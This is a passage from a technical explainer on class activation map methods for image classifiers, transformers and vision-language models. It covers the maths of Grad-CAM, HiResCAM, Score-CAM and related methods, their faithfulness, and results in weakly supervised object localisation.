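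For each map, they computed the L2 distance from a map of the locations the model had used, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding cells. HiResCAM's distance was 0 for every class by construction, because for these networks the HiResCAM map is the map of locations used. That result restates the proof, so only Grad-CAM's distances are new information. They were above zero in all 20 classes, ranging from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes in the ResNet, and from 0.70 for potted plants to 2.80 for aeroplanes in the DenseNet. The distances show that the maps differ, but it is hard to tell from them how visible the difference is, because L2 distance depends on the number of cells and does not distinguish a small error everywhere from a large one in a few places.

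Draelos and Carin compared the ResNet's two maps in a crowd study. They chose 250 image-class pairs at random and showed the two maps for each pair side by side, without saying which was which. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, compared the highlighted areas by size, by smoothness or roundness, and by how well they focused on the named object. They could also rate the maps as equal. Five people answered each question about each pair, for a total of 3,750 answers from 42 workers.

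The workers judged the Grad-CAM area to be bigger more often than the HiResCAM area in 16 of the 20 classes, with a tie for cows, and smoother or rounder more often in all 20. For potted plants, though, 68% of answers called the HiResCAM area bigger and 22% the Grad-CAM area.

Workers also found Grad-CAM more focused on the object in 18 classes. For sofas, 80% of answers favoured Grad-CAM and 13% favoured HiResCAM. Grad-CAM also matched the objects' outlines slightly better, with an average IoU of 31.8% against HiResCAM's 29.1% in the ResNet, and 29.4% against 28.9% in the DenseNet. So for these networks, Grad-CAM is more plausible and a better starting point for outlining objects, even though it departs from the model's calculation. Draelos and Carin suggest that Grad-CAM overemphasises a few strong feature maps, which in a worked example happened to cover more of the object.

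### Grad-CAM++ and positive gradients

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) designed *Grad-CAM++* to produce better maps for pictures that contain several objects of the same class. They illustrate the problem with three feature maps of 80 cells each, in which the relevant patterns cover 15, 4 and 2 cells. If the value and the gradient are both 1 in every active cell and 0 elsewhere, Grad-CAM's weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. The smallest patch then appears less than a seventh as bright as the largest, although each of its cells matters just as much. The later HiResCAM would give every active cell in this example the value 1.

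Grad-CAM++ keeps one weight per feature map but replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients:

$$\alpha_k^c = \sum_{x,y} a_k^c(x,y)\,\max\big(g_k^c(x,y),\,0\big), \qquad a_k^c(x,y) = \frac{1}{2 + g_k^c(x,y)\sum_{u,v} f_k(u,v)}$$

The coefficient $a_k^c(x,y)$ is zero where the gradient is zero. The original derivation uses second and third derivatives, but these reduce to powers of the ordinary gradient when the target is the exponential of the class score and the last layers are linear or piecewise linear. One backward pass is then enough, as for Grad-CAM.

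Lerma and Lucas argue that the derivation fails because it has only one equation per class to determine a separate coefficient for every cell of every map, which leaves infinitely many solutions. It also treats the coefficients as constants when differentiating, although they depend on the features.

In practice, the formula usually has little effect because its coefficients are almost constant. For a sample image in VGG-16, nearly all of them lay between 0.48 and 0.53, because the second term in the denominator was small compared with 2. Lerma and Lucas found the same concentration around one half across 10,000 images. Rescaling removes a constant factor, which leaves Grad-CAM with positive gradients only. Occasionally the denominator comes close to zero and the coefficient becomes very large in magnitude; the most extreme value they found was about −1.4 million.

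They then tested how much of the improvement over Grad-CAM comes from the coefficients. They darkened each picture according to its heatmap, so that only the highlighted areas stayed bright, and ran the network again. On 4,219 pictures that it had classified correctly with a probability above 0.5, the class probability was on average 1.24 times as high with Grad-CAM++ as with Grad-CAM. Dropping the negative gradients alone raised it by a factor of 1.16, so Grad-CAM++ improved on this simpler version by a factor of only 1.06. When they computed the gradients from probabilities, that factor fell to 1.01.

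Because Grad-CAM++ drops negative gradients, it ignores feature maps with negative output weights, so it does not reduce to the class activation map even in a pooled network. In the dog example, it gives the second feature map a weight of zero, and the heatmap shows a cell as evidence for a dog even when the two patterns cancel out there.

### Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM

Instead of differentiating the network, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM change something and record the new score. Score-CAM, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, introduced, enlarges each feature map to the size of the photograph and uses it as a mask. Areas where the pattern occurs stay visible and the rest turns dark. The weight comes from the class score of the masked picture:

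$$\alpha_k^c = S_c(I \odot m_k)$$

Here $m_k$ is the enlarged feature map, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The method then normalises these scores across the feature maps. It needs an additional run of the whole network for each map, so a network with 512 maps in its last layer, like the ResNet in Draelos and Carin's tests, needs 512 additional runs to explain one picture.

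Masked pictures differ from the photographs the network was trained on, and Eshghi and colleagues note that such methods can be sensitive to mask design. The weight also measures what a mask reveals, which may have little to do with how the network uses the feature map. Suppose a filter responds to fur but has an output weight of zero for "dog". Its mask still uncovers the dog, so the network recognises the dog and Score-CAM gives the filter a high weight.

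Ablation-CAM removes feature maps one at a time. It sets all the cells of map $k$ to zero and measures how far the score falls:

$$\alpha_k^c = S_c - S_c^{(k \to 0)}$$

When the original score is positive, dividing by it, as some versions do, changes only the scale of the map. The image doesn't have to go through the convolutional layers again, so each additional run covers only the layers after the feature maps.

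In a pooled network, removing map $k$ lowers the score by $w_k^c F_k$, the output weight multiplied by the map's average. Ablation-CAM multiplies the feature map by this drop, so doubling the strength of a pattern quadruples its part of the Ablation-CAM map but only doubles its part of the class activation map. The weights are a sensible measure of how much each feature map contributes, but the heatmap is no longer a decomposition of the score.

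*FD-CAM* (2022), which proposes combining gradients and scores, compares methods on images with several objects of one class. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ missed some of the objects. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM did better but also highlighted less relevant areas. These selected examples mainly show how well the maps cover the objects.

### LayerCAM and Eigen-CAM

Researchers can apply most of these methods to earlier layers, whose finer grids could give more detail, but the results are usually worse. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM became worse at localising objects as they moved to shallower layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet. *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations* (2023) reports that Grad-CAM and Score-CAM also did significantly worse at earlier layers in tests that delete or insert the highlighted pixels. One likely reason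 is that each map gets only a single weight. An early filter may respond to edges all over the picture, and one number can't separate the edges of a dog from those of the fence behind it.

LayerCAM gives each cell its own weight, as HiResCAM does, but keeps only positive gradients:

$$L_c(x,y) = \max\Big(\sum_k \max\big(g_k^c(x,y),\,0\big)\, f_k(x,y),\; 0\Big)$$

It needs one forward and one backward pass. For the two-cell example, it gives 6 and 0, the same as HiResCAM. If the second weight is −1, it still gives 6 and 0, although the score is 4, because it discards the evidence against the class. Gradients become noisier in shallow layers, so a finer grid can show more noise along with more detail.

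Eigen-CAM weights the feature maps without using gradients or the class. It arranges the maps as a matrix $A$, with one row for each cell and one column for each map. The weights are the first right singular vector $v$ of $A$, which is the unit-length vector that makes the sum of the squared entries of $Av$ as large as possible. The heatmap is $Av$, and computing it takes one forward pass and a standard matrix calculation.

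Eigen-CAM produces the same heatmap for every class. In the example with a dog and a cat, the feature maps don't overlap, and the one with a single cell of 4 is stronger overall than the one with two cells of 2. Eigen-CAM therefore gives the stronger map all the weight and highlights only the top left corner for both "dog" and "cat", although most of the cat score came from the bottom row. It can help find a prominent object, but it can't show why the network chose one class over another.

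### Saturation and completeness

Because gradients only describe tiny changes, they can be close to zero where the score has levelled off, even for a feature that matters a great deal. This is gradient saturation. Suppose two feature maps have one cell each, with values $f_1$ and $f_2$, and the later layers compute

$$S = \min(f_1 + f_2,\; 1)$$

If both features are 1, the score is 1. A slight change to either feature has no effect, so both gradients are zero and the Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps are empty, even though the score would be 0 without the two features. Ablation-CAM also fails here, because removing either feature alone leaves the score at 1.

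Integrated Gradients, a method that originally assigned importance to pixels, solves this problem by starting from a baseline. In the example, the baseline is 0 for both features. The method raises the features together from the baseline to their actual values, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the change in each feature:

$$a_i = (f_i - f_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(f' + t\,(f - f')\big)}{\partial f_i}\, dt$$

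The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path, until the sum of the features reaches 1, and 0 for the second half. Each feature therefore receives 0.5, and these values add up to the whole score.

This property is called completeness. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, define it as the requirement that the importance values add up to the score, or to the change in score from a baseline:

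$$\sum_i a_i = S(f) - S(f')$$

The class activation map of a pooled network is complete if the baseline sets the last feature maps to zero, because the score is then just the bias. HiResCAM is complete for any network with a single fully connected layer after the feature maps. With this baseline, saturation doesn't affect either method, since the score is a weighted sum of the features and never levels off.

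Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a payoff between players, are also complete. A player's Shapley value is the average amount it adds when players join one at a time, taken over every possible order. In the example, whichever feature comes first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each again receives 0.5. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) uses Shapley values to give Grad-CAM a theoretical foundation.

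Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Not All CAMs Are Complete*, use completeness as the criterion for choosing the weights of gradient-based maps. They look for weights that minimise infidelity, which is the squared difference between the change in score a map predicts and the actual change, averaged over many changes to the input. They claim to prove that completeness is necessary and sufficient for weights to be optimal by this measure. From this they conclude that variants of Grad-CAM based on SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, are suboptimal.

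The two-cell example seems to contradict this, since Grad-CAM's values of 3 and 3 add up to the score of 6 and still put half of the evidence in the wrong place. The answer lies in what has to add up. Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2024), in *Expected Grad-CAM*, an earlier version of the work, state the condition for a perturbation $I$, which can be any change to the input:

$$I^T \Phi = S(x) - S(x - I)$$

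Here $\Phi$ holds the importance values. Applied to single cells, this is much stricter than requiring a correct total. Grad-CAM's map predicts that erasing either cell will lower the score by 3 points. The actual drops are 6 and 0, so the squared error is 9 for each cell. The error is zero only when both cells are erased together. HiResCAM predicts all three changes correctly.

Integrated Gradients also depends on the choice of baseline. It multiplies by the difference from the baseline, so a black pixel gets no importance if the baseline is a black image, even if the pixel is part of a black dog that the network recognised. Expected Grad-CAM, proposed by Buono and colleagues, therefore draws many baselines from a set of real images and averages over them, with additional smoothing. This addresses both saturation and the dependence on one baseline, but it requires many passes through the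 network. The 2024 version still averages the result over positions to get one weight per feature map, so it can't distinguish the two cells in the example any better than Grad-CAM can.

*Soft Local Completeness* (2025) takes the opposite view, that completeness over the whole map is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation. It argues that rescaling a map until its sum is right makes it complete without adding information about the model, and that several well-regarded methods do well in tests without being complete. The two-cell example supports this point about the total, since a map with values of 12 and 0 is not complete but puts all the evidence in the right cell. Readers need completeness if they want to know how many points of the score each region supplied, but not if they only want to know where the evidence is.

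The table compares the methods at the last convolutional layer, where $K$ is the number of feature maps. The guarantees apply before clipping and rescaling.

| Method | Source of the weights | Passes through the network | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class activation map | Output weights | One forward | Each cell is its exact contribution to the score, up to a constant factor, in networks with global average pooling and one linear layer |
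| Grad-CAM | Gradients averaged over each map | One forward, one partial backward | Same as the class activation map in those networks, none in others |
| HiResCAM | Gradient in each cell | One forward, one partial backward | Each cell is its exact contribution to the score in networks with one fully connected layer after the feature maps, with or without pooling |
| Grad-CAM++ | Weighted sum of positive gradients | One forward, one partial backward | None |
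| LayerCAM | Positive gradient in each cell | One forward, one partial backward | None in general, because it drops negative gradients |
| Score-CAM | Score of the image masked by each map | $K$ + 1 forward | None |
| Ablation-CAM | Fall in score when each map is removed | One forward, $K$ partial forward | None for the heatmap |
| Eigen-CAM | Strongest common pattern in the maps | One forward, plus a matrix calculation | None, and the map is the same for every class |
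| Expected Grad-CAM | Gradients averaged over many baselines, then over each map | Many forward and backward | Claimed minimum infidelity for its weights, but no exact contribution for each cell |

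## Class activation maps for transformers and image-text models

Whether a class activation map is exact depends on how a network computes the class score from its last features, which vision transformers do in one of two ways. They first cut the image into square patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, and turn each patch into a token, a list of numbers that encodes the patch's content and position. A series of blocks then updates the tokens. In each block, attention adds to every token a weighted sum of information from all the tokens, with weights computed from the tokens themselves, and a small network processes each token separately. Finally, a linear layer computes the class scores from either the average of the patch tokens or a class token, an extra token that belongs to no patch and collects information through attention.

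### Averaged tokens and class tokens

Let $t_{n,k}$ be number $k$ in the final token of patch $n$. If the network averages its $N$ patch tokens and nothing nonlinear follows, the class score without its bias is

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \,\frac{1}{N}\sum_n t_{n,k} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \Big(\sum_k w_k^c\, t_{n,k}\Big)$$

The sum in brackets is the class activation map. The $k$-th entries of all the tokens, arranged on the grid of patches, replace feature map $k$, and the decomposition is as exact as in a convolutional network.

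With a class token $t_*$, the score is $S_c = \sum_k w_k^c\, t_{*,k}$, which doesn't include the final patch tokens. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) point out in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that the gradient at this last output is zero for every token except the class token. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps of the final patch tokens would therefore be zero everywhere. A method can use an earlier layer instead, but the tokens there affect the score through attention and other nonlinear steps, so the score is no longer an exact sum of patch contributions.

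Even where the sum is exact, it is a weaker guide to which parts of the image produced the score than it is for a convolutional network. A convolutional receptive field grows gradually around a cell, while attention can bring information from anywhere in the image into a token from the first block onwards. Suppose an image has only two patches, whose tokens would contribute 8 and 0 to the "dog" map. If attention replaces each token with the average of the two, both contribute 4. The map is flat and its average is exactly the score, 4, although all the evidence came from the first patch.

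In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) show how far this mixing goes. They trained a linear classifier on single patch tokens from Swin-S, a transformer that averages its tokens. Given one ordinary token chosen at random from each image, the classifier identified the correct ImageNet class 74.1% of the time, compared with 82.0% for the average of all the tokens. Some of those tokens lay on the object, but a single patch would rarely be enough to identify the correct class out of 1,000 without information from the rest of the image.

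### High-norm tokens in the background

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports the most serious problem with reading a token's value as evidence from its own patch. In the largest version of DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, about 2% of the patch tokens had a norm (vector length) roughly ten times that of the others. These tokens mostly belonged to uniform background patches that closely resembled their neighbours. They emerged around layer 15 of 40, after about a third of the training, and only in the three largest of the six model sizes tested.

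Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on the tokens to find out what they contained. High-norm tokens were worse than normal ones for predicting a patch's position in the image (22.8% accuracy versus 41.7%) and its pixels, but better for predicting the class of the whole image. On photographs of aircraft types, accuracy was 79.1% with one high-norm token, 17.1% with one normal token and 87.3% with the class token. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the model reuses patches with little useful information to store information about the whole image.

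If a classifier with averaged tokens did the same, a patch of empty sky could supply much of the score for an aircraft type. The class activation map would correctly show that token's contribution but wrongly suggest that the sky itself was evidence for the class. It is unclear how often this happens. Baxevanakis and colleagues confirmed the finding for DINOv2 and also found high-norm tokens in smaller models, but the two token-averaging transformers they tested gave mixed results. The tokens with the highest norms predicted the class slightly better than normal ones in Swin-S (76.2% against 74.1%) and worse in PVT-b2 (63.5% against 69.3%). They also found bright spots in attention maps at tokens with normal norms, so the absence of high-norm tokens does not guarantee a clean attention map.

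Darcet and colleagues' remedy is to add registers, extra learned tokens that belong to no patch and that the model discards at the end. With registers, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared. In DINOv2, the success rate of LOST, a method that finds objects without labels, rose from 35.3% to 55.4% on PASCAL VOC 2007, although it fell slightly in OpenCLIP, a model trained on images and text. Adding registers this way requires retraining the model. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) avoids this by editing the activity of the neurons that create the high-norm tokens. *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* (2025) reports that disruptive tokens can have low norms too, so removing the high-norm ones may not be enough. Neither trained registers nor editing neuron activity stops attention from mixing information among the ordinary tokens.

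### TS-CAM

*TS-CAM* (Gao, Wan and colleagues, 2021) locates objects using only image-level labels. It builds a class activation map and an attention map from the same transformer and multiplies them.

For the first map, they arrange the final patch tokens on a grid and apply a 3 × 3 convolution with one output per class. The convolution gives each patch $n$ a value $m_c(n)$ for class $c$. During training, the class score is the average of these values, so the first map is an exact class activation map for the new output layer.

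The second map comes from the class token. In each of the $L$ blocks, its attention weights record how much information it takes from each patch. Gao and colleagues average the weights over the block's attention heads, which are parallel sets of weights, and then over all blocks. The final map is the product of the two:

$$A(n) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l} A_l(n), \qquad M_c(n) = A(n)\, m_c(n)$$

The attention map $A$ is the same for every class. Multiplying it by $m_c$ makes the result depend on the class, but the values no longer average to the class score.

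Gao and colleagues tested each part separately on photographs of birds and on ImageNet. The figures are the percentage of images for which the top predicted class was correct and the box had an IoU above 0.5:

| Map | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Token class map $m_c$ alone | 17.7 | 34.9 |
| Attention map $A$ alone | 58.9 | 43.0 |
| TS-CAM, the product of both | 71.3 | 53.4 |
| Ordinary class activation map, VGG-16 | 44.2 | 42.8 |

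The only transformer map that adds up to the score is by far the worst at locating objects. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the final patch tokens being so similar that their class values hardly separate the object from the background. Heavy mixing would produce that similarity. Attention alone does well on the birds, where there is usually one obvious object, but on ImageNet it does only about as well as the VGG-16 map. *Discriminative Sampling of Proposals in Self-Supervised Transformers for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2022) notes that averaging all the attention maps can bring in noise and background.

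### Relevance propagation

Attention weights show how much information moves between tokens, but not whether it raises or lowers a class score. Chefer and colleagues therefore trace the score back through the whole network. They start with a relevance of 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the others. At each layer, they divide the relevance $R_i$ of an output among its inputs $x_j$ in proportion to their positive contributions:

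$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{\max(x_j w_{ji},\,0)}{\sum_{j'} \max(x_{j'} w_{j'i},\,0)}\, R_i$$

If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to an output, they receive three quarters and one quarter of its relevance. Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

Skip connections and attention need special treatment in a transformer because each combines two computed quantities. A skip connection adds a block's input to its output, which can produce enormous relevance values with opposite signs. Attention multiplies its weights by information from the tokens, which changes the total relevance. In both cases, Chefer and colleagues rescale the relevance assigned to the two quantities so that it adds up to the original total.

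This gives a relevance value for every attention weight. For each block $b$, they multiply these values by the gradients of the class score with respect to the same weights, set negative products to zero and average over the heads. They then add the identity matrix $I$, which represents each token keeping its own information, and multiply the matrices of all $B$ blocks:

$$\bar{A}_b = I + \operatorname{mean}_{h}\Big[\max\big(\nabla A_b \odot R_b,\; 0\big)\Big], \qquad C = \bar{A}_1 \bar{A}_2 \cdots \bar{A}_B$$

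Here block 1 is closest to the output. The multiplication accounts for indirect routes. If the class token draws on another token with a value of 0.5, and that token drew on a patch with a value of 0.4 in an earlier block, the route adds 0.2 to the patch's total. The heatmap is the class token's row of $C$, without the token's entry for itself. Its values don't add up to the class score, because the gradients and the clipping come after the relevance has been divided.

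Chefer and colleagues tested the method on ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer with a class token, by masking the most relevant pixels of ImageNet photographs first and measuring the area under the accuracy curve. A lower value means that accuracy fell faster. Their method scored 17.0, compared with 20.1 for attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices without relevance or gradients and gives the same map for every class. Grad-CAM scored 34.1, but they had to adapt it, using the class token's attention as the feature map, so this result is weak evidence of how Grad-CAM performs on convolutional networks. When they masked the least relevant pixels first, where a higher value is better, their method scored only slightly higher than rollout, 54.2 compared with 53.1. Using just the block closest to the output raised their method's first score to 18.0, so tracing the earlier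 blocks accounts for a small part of the improvement.

### Transformers with readable patch contributions

Another option is to change the transformer so that its score can be divided among the patches. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, did this with two restrictions. Patch tokens never exchange information through attention, and the class token changes only by adding what attention collects from the patches. The final class token is then a sum of vectors $v_l(n)$, one for each layer $l$ and patch $n$, and the linear classifier can score each of them:

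$$S_c = \sum_n \Big(\sum_l \sum_k w_k^c\, v_{l,k}(n)\Big)$$

The sum in brackets is the patch's value in the heatmap. Jeanneret and colleagues spread the class token's starting value and the bias terms evenly over the patches, so the map adds up to the class score. The contributions still depend on one another because attention weights add up to one across the patches, so erasing one patch changes the weights and contributions of the others.

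The restrictions reduce accuracy. The larger model, HiT-B, correctly classified 75.0% of ImageNet images, while DeiT-B, a comparable ordinary transformer, classified 81.1%. HiT-B still does some mixing by averaging groups of 2 × 2 neighbouring tokens between layers, and without that step its accuracy was 71.5%. In a smaller version, replacing the averaging with a convolution that mixes neighbouring patches more thoroughly raised accuracy from 65.6% to 75.9%, but made it impossible to separate the contributions of individual patches.

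To test the maps, Jeanneret and colleagues started from a blank image and restored the highlighted regions first. On the same network, the average probability of the original class was 0.57 with the model's own map, 0.49 with Grad-CAM and 0.40 with an adapted rollout. They add that the map shows where the model made its decision but not which features it used there.

### A text prompt in place of a class

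CLIP, an image-text model from OpenAI, has no fixed list of classes. One network turns an image into a vector $F$, another turns a text prompt $p$ into a vector $v^p$, and training makes the vectors of matching images and texts similar. The score is their cosine similarity:

$$s_p = \frac{\sum_k v_k^p F_k}{\lVert v^p\rVert\, \lVert F\rVert}$$

The prompt's vector replaces the output weights $w^c$. If $F$ were an average over cells, the map would be a weighted sum of the features in each cell, divided by the lengths of $F$ and the prompt's vector. The map's values would average to the similarity, but erasing a cell would also change the length of $F$, so the similarity would not fall by exactly that cell's contribution. The transformer version of CLIP uses a class token instead of an average, so its similarity can't be decomposed this way.

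Different prompts give the feature maps different weights. In the earlier example with two feature maps, suppose the prompt "dog" has the weights 3 and −1, which give 12 and 0 in the top row and −2 in both cells of the bottom row. If "dog on grass" has the weights 2 and 2, the map becomes 8 and 0 in the top row and 4 in both bottom cells. The bottom row changes from evidence against the prompt to evidence for it, even though the picture and the model are the same. Eshghi and colleagues list this sensitivity to prompts as a recurring gap in methods built on image-text models. A heatmap from CLIP therefore needs to be shown with the exact prompt that produced it.

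*gScoreCAM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) adapts Score-CAM to CLIP. Score-CAM runs the model again for each feature map, so it is slow on a model with thousands of channels. Many of CLIP's channels are also noisy, according to Replicate's *gscorecam-clip-analyzer*, a hosted version of the code. gScoreCAM first computes the gradient of the prompt's score, keeps only the channels with the highest gradients, and then applies Score-CAM to those channels. According to the project page, *gScoreCAM, What objects is CLIP looking at?*, it keeps 300 of 3,072 channels.

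Chen and colleagues report that gScoreCAM located objects about as well as Score-CAM and ran 8 to 10 times faster. They found the largest gains over other methods in scenes with several objects. These tests measured localisation but did not assess the heatmaps' faithfulness to the model.

### AnswerMap

Newer vision-language models answer questions about images in words, and relevance propagation extends to image-text transformers, as *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021) proposes. It requires access to the model's internals. *AnswerMap* (2026), from September 2026, needs only the probabilities of the model's answers. It cuts the image into $K$ horizontal and $K$ vertical bands, shows each band to the model alone and asks whether the thing in question is in it. The value of a cell is the product of the "yes" probabilities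 for its row and column:

$$M_{ij} = p_i^{\text{row}}\, p_j^{\text{col}}$$

An 8 × 8 map takes 16 questions, compared with 65 runs for occlusion on the same grid. However, when there are two matching objects, the map can also give high scores to empty areas. If the objects lie in the top left and bottom right corners and each of their bands gets a probability of 0.9, all four corners receive 0.81, including the two empty ones.

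The first test checks whether the map agrees with where the model points. Qwen3-VL-4B, an openly available model, pointed to objects described in 800 queries. Each method's score is the probability that its map ranked the cell the model pointed to above a random one, so 0.5 is chance. AnswerMap scored 0.82, relevance propagation 0.66, occlusion 0.65 and attention from its best layer 0.38. A version that multiplies a 3 × 3 and a 5 × 5 map, also using 16 questions, reached 0.85. Because the test compares two ways of asking the model where something is, agreement between them is weak evidence about what an earlier answer relied on.

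Deleting parts of the image checks this more directly. For questions about text in photographs that the model had answered correctly, the test greyed out the eight highest-scoring cells, an eighth of the image, and repeated the question. The answer changed in 53.4% of cases with AnswerMap, 48.8% with occlusion, 36.8% with relevance propagation, 18.8% with attention and 8.2% with a random region. On three other models, two of them larger versions of Qwen3-VL and one from another family, AnswerMap led occlusion by less than one percentage point, so its advantage there is mainly that it needs fewer runs. On GQA, a set of questions about objects and their relations, deleting AnswerMap's region changed only 22.4% of the correct answers, so in most cases the model could answer without it.

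Because each band appears alone, the map measures whether that band is enough for a "yes". The model may use different parts of the picture when given the whole image. The method also works on closed models that return answer probabilities. *AnswerMap* demonstrates this on GPT-6-sol with a few pictures, but reports the pointing and deletion tests only for the open models.

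## Discriminative regions and whole objects

The label "bird" does not specify where the bird is. It also does not specify whether to locate the bird's head, the whole bird, or the bird together with its branch. *Weakly Supervised Object Localization and Detection* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2021) lists this ambiguity among the main challenges of learning locations from whole-image labels. A class activation map highlights whatever separates one class from the others, which is often only part of the object. Most research on weakly supervised localisation since 2015 has tried to get from this discriminative region to the whole object. The usual task is to find one object of a known class in each picture. Finding every object, called detection, is harder.

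### From heatmap to box

To draw the box, Zhou and colleagues keep the cells whose value is above 20% of the map's maximum, choose the largest connected group, and put the smallest possible rectangle around it. If the strongest cell has a value of 20, every cell above 4 stays. Choosing the largest group removes stray patches, but it can also cut an object short. A thin branch in front of a bird may split the map into two groups, and the box then covers only part of the bird. For the ImageNet test, which allows five guesses, they repeat the procedure with the maps of the five most probable classes.

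A map that covers only part of an object usually fails the test. Suppose a bird fills 8 × 6 cells of the grid and the map highlights only its head, which fills 3 × 3 cells. The box around the head lies entirely on the bird, but its IoU is 9/48, or about 0.19, below the required 0.5.

### The ImageNet results of 2015

The table shows the share of ImageNet test photographs on which each method failed.

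| Method | Trained on boxes | Top-5 localisation error |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | Yes | 26.7% |
| OverFeat | Yes | 29.9% |
| AlexNet | Yes | 34.2% |
| Class activation maps from a modified GoogLeNet, with extra heuristics | No | 37.1% |
| The same maps without the heuristics | No | 42.9% |
| Gradient maps (Simonyan and colleagues) | No | 46.4% |

Zhou and colleagues called their maps' 37.1% error rate surprisingly close to AlexNet's 34.2%, but AlexNet was the older and weaker network. The maps' error rate was over ten percentage points higher than that of a GoogLeNet trained on bounding boxes, and they acknowledged that there was a long way to go.

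The version with heuristics guessed a tight and a loose box for each of the two most probable classes and a loose box for the third, instead of one box for each of five classes. It gave up two guesses about the class to get two more about the size of the object. Zhou and colleagues kept this rule because it improved results on the validation set, which has boxes drawn by people. Those boxes therefore influenced how the maps were read, although the network never trained on any boxes.

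A finer grid also improved localisation. On the validation set, the original GoogLeNet, with 7 × 7 cells, had a top-5 localisation error of 49.34%. The modified version, with 14 × 14 cells, reduced this to 43.00%, although the original was better at classification.

Grad-CAM located objects about as well as class activation mapping on VGG-16. In their main comparison, Selvaraju and colleagues reported validation localization errors of 56.51% with one guess and 46.41% with five, against 57.20% and 45.14% for class activation mapping. Grad-CAM's small lead with one guess comes from classification, because it used the original network and avoided the accuracy lost in retraining. Among the photographs that each network classified correctly, Grad-CAM's box was good enough in about 62% and the class activation map's in about 64%.

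On CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, Zhou and colleagues located 41.0% of the birds at an IoU of 0.5, compared with 5.5% by chance. Cropping the photographs to boxes drawn by people raised the accuracy of species recognition to 70.5%, and cropping to the often imprecise heatmap boxes achieved almost two thirds of that improvement.

### Why a bird's head is enough

A classifier learns by reducing a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class. If a bird's head alone brings that probability to 99%, the loss is about 0.01. Learning to recognise the wings and tail as well can lower the loss by no more than that, so training does little to make the classifier use the rest of the bird. Features that all birds share help even less to tell species apart, because they also raise the scores of the wrong species.

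The pooling method affects how much of an object the network learns to use. Oquab, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Is Object Localization for Free?*, used max pooling and located a point on the object instead of its full extent. Zhou and colleagues argued that average pooling would find more of the object. The derivative of the pooled value is the same for every cell with average pooling, but with max pooling it is 1 for the highest cell and 0 for all the others. If an animal's head produces the highest value, a stronger response to its tail has no effect on the max-pooled value as long as the head's is still higher. With average pooling, the stronger response raises the score, and low values anywhere on the animal lower the average.

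To test this, they trained the same modified GoogLeNet both ways. The top-5 localisation error was 43.00% with average pooling and 45.26% with max pooling. Classification errors explain little of the difference, because among photographs with the correct class in the top five, the boxes were good enough in about 66% of cases with average pooling and 64% with max pooling. The result supports the argument, but the effect is small. Average pooling rewards a network for finding more of the object but doesn't require it to, since a grid of 16 cells with a value of 16 in one cell and 0 in the rest has the same average as a grid with a value of 1 in every cell.

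### Hiding the most distinctive part

If the head is enough, hiding it during training should force the network to learn the rest. Several methods from 2017 to 2019 follow this idea. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, describe how they work:

- Hide-and-Seek divides each training picture into a grid and hides random patches.
- ACoL, the method for which Zhang, Wei and colleagues reordered the last layers of the network, has two classifiers. One finds the highest-scoring region and erases it from the feature maps, and the other has to recognise the class from what remains.
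- ADL needs only one classifier. At each training step, it either erases the highest-scoring region or strengthens the important ones, so that accuracy does not suffer too much.
- CutMix pastes a patch of one training picture into another and mixes their labels as well.

A fifth method, SPG, makes rough masks of the object and background from the network's own maps and uses them as extra training targets, without hiding anything.

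Published results appeared to improve steadily. On bird images, the share with both the right class and a good bounding box rose from 49.4% with class activation maps to 62.3% with ADL. On ImageNet, it rose from 43.6% to 48.7%.

Erasing is risky because the next most useful evidence may not be part of the object. Zhu, She and colleagues (2021), in *Background-aware Classification Activation Map for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, argue that these methods inevitably increase the response to the background, especially background that helps to identify the class. In their example, the tree trunk scores higher for "woodpecker" than the bird's tail, so no threshold can keep the tail and drop the trunk. They attribute the problem to the training data, where every picture contains an object and the network therefore has no examples of pure background. To address this, they separate likely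 object regions from likely background within each picture and train a second classifier for the background.

### Three faults in the calculation

In *Rethinking Class Activation Mapping for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Bae, Noh and Kim (2020) looked for the cause in the map itself and identified three faults. They also described these faults in a workshop paper, *Revisiting Class Activation Mapping for Learning from Imperfect Data*.

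Average pooling gives larger weights to feature maps that are active over a small area. Suppose a grid has 16 cells, and one filter responds to a bird's head with a value of 4 in one cell, while another responds to its body with 4 in eight other cells. Their averages are 0.25 and 2. For each to add 2 points to the class score, the head filter needs a weight of 8 and the body filter a weight of 1. The class activation map multiplies the original cell values by these weights, giving 32 for the head and 4 for each body cell. The threshold is 20% of the maximum, or 6.4, so the box contains only the head, although the body contributed just as much to the score. If the network averaged only over active cells, both filters would have an average of 4 and could have equal weights, and the box would cover the whole bird.

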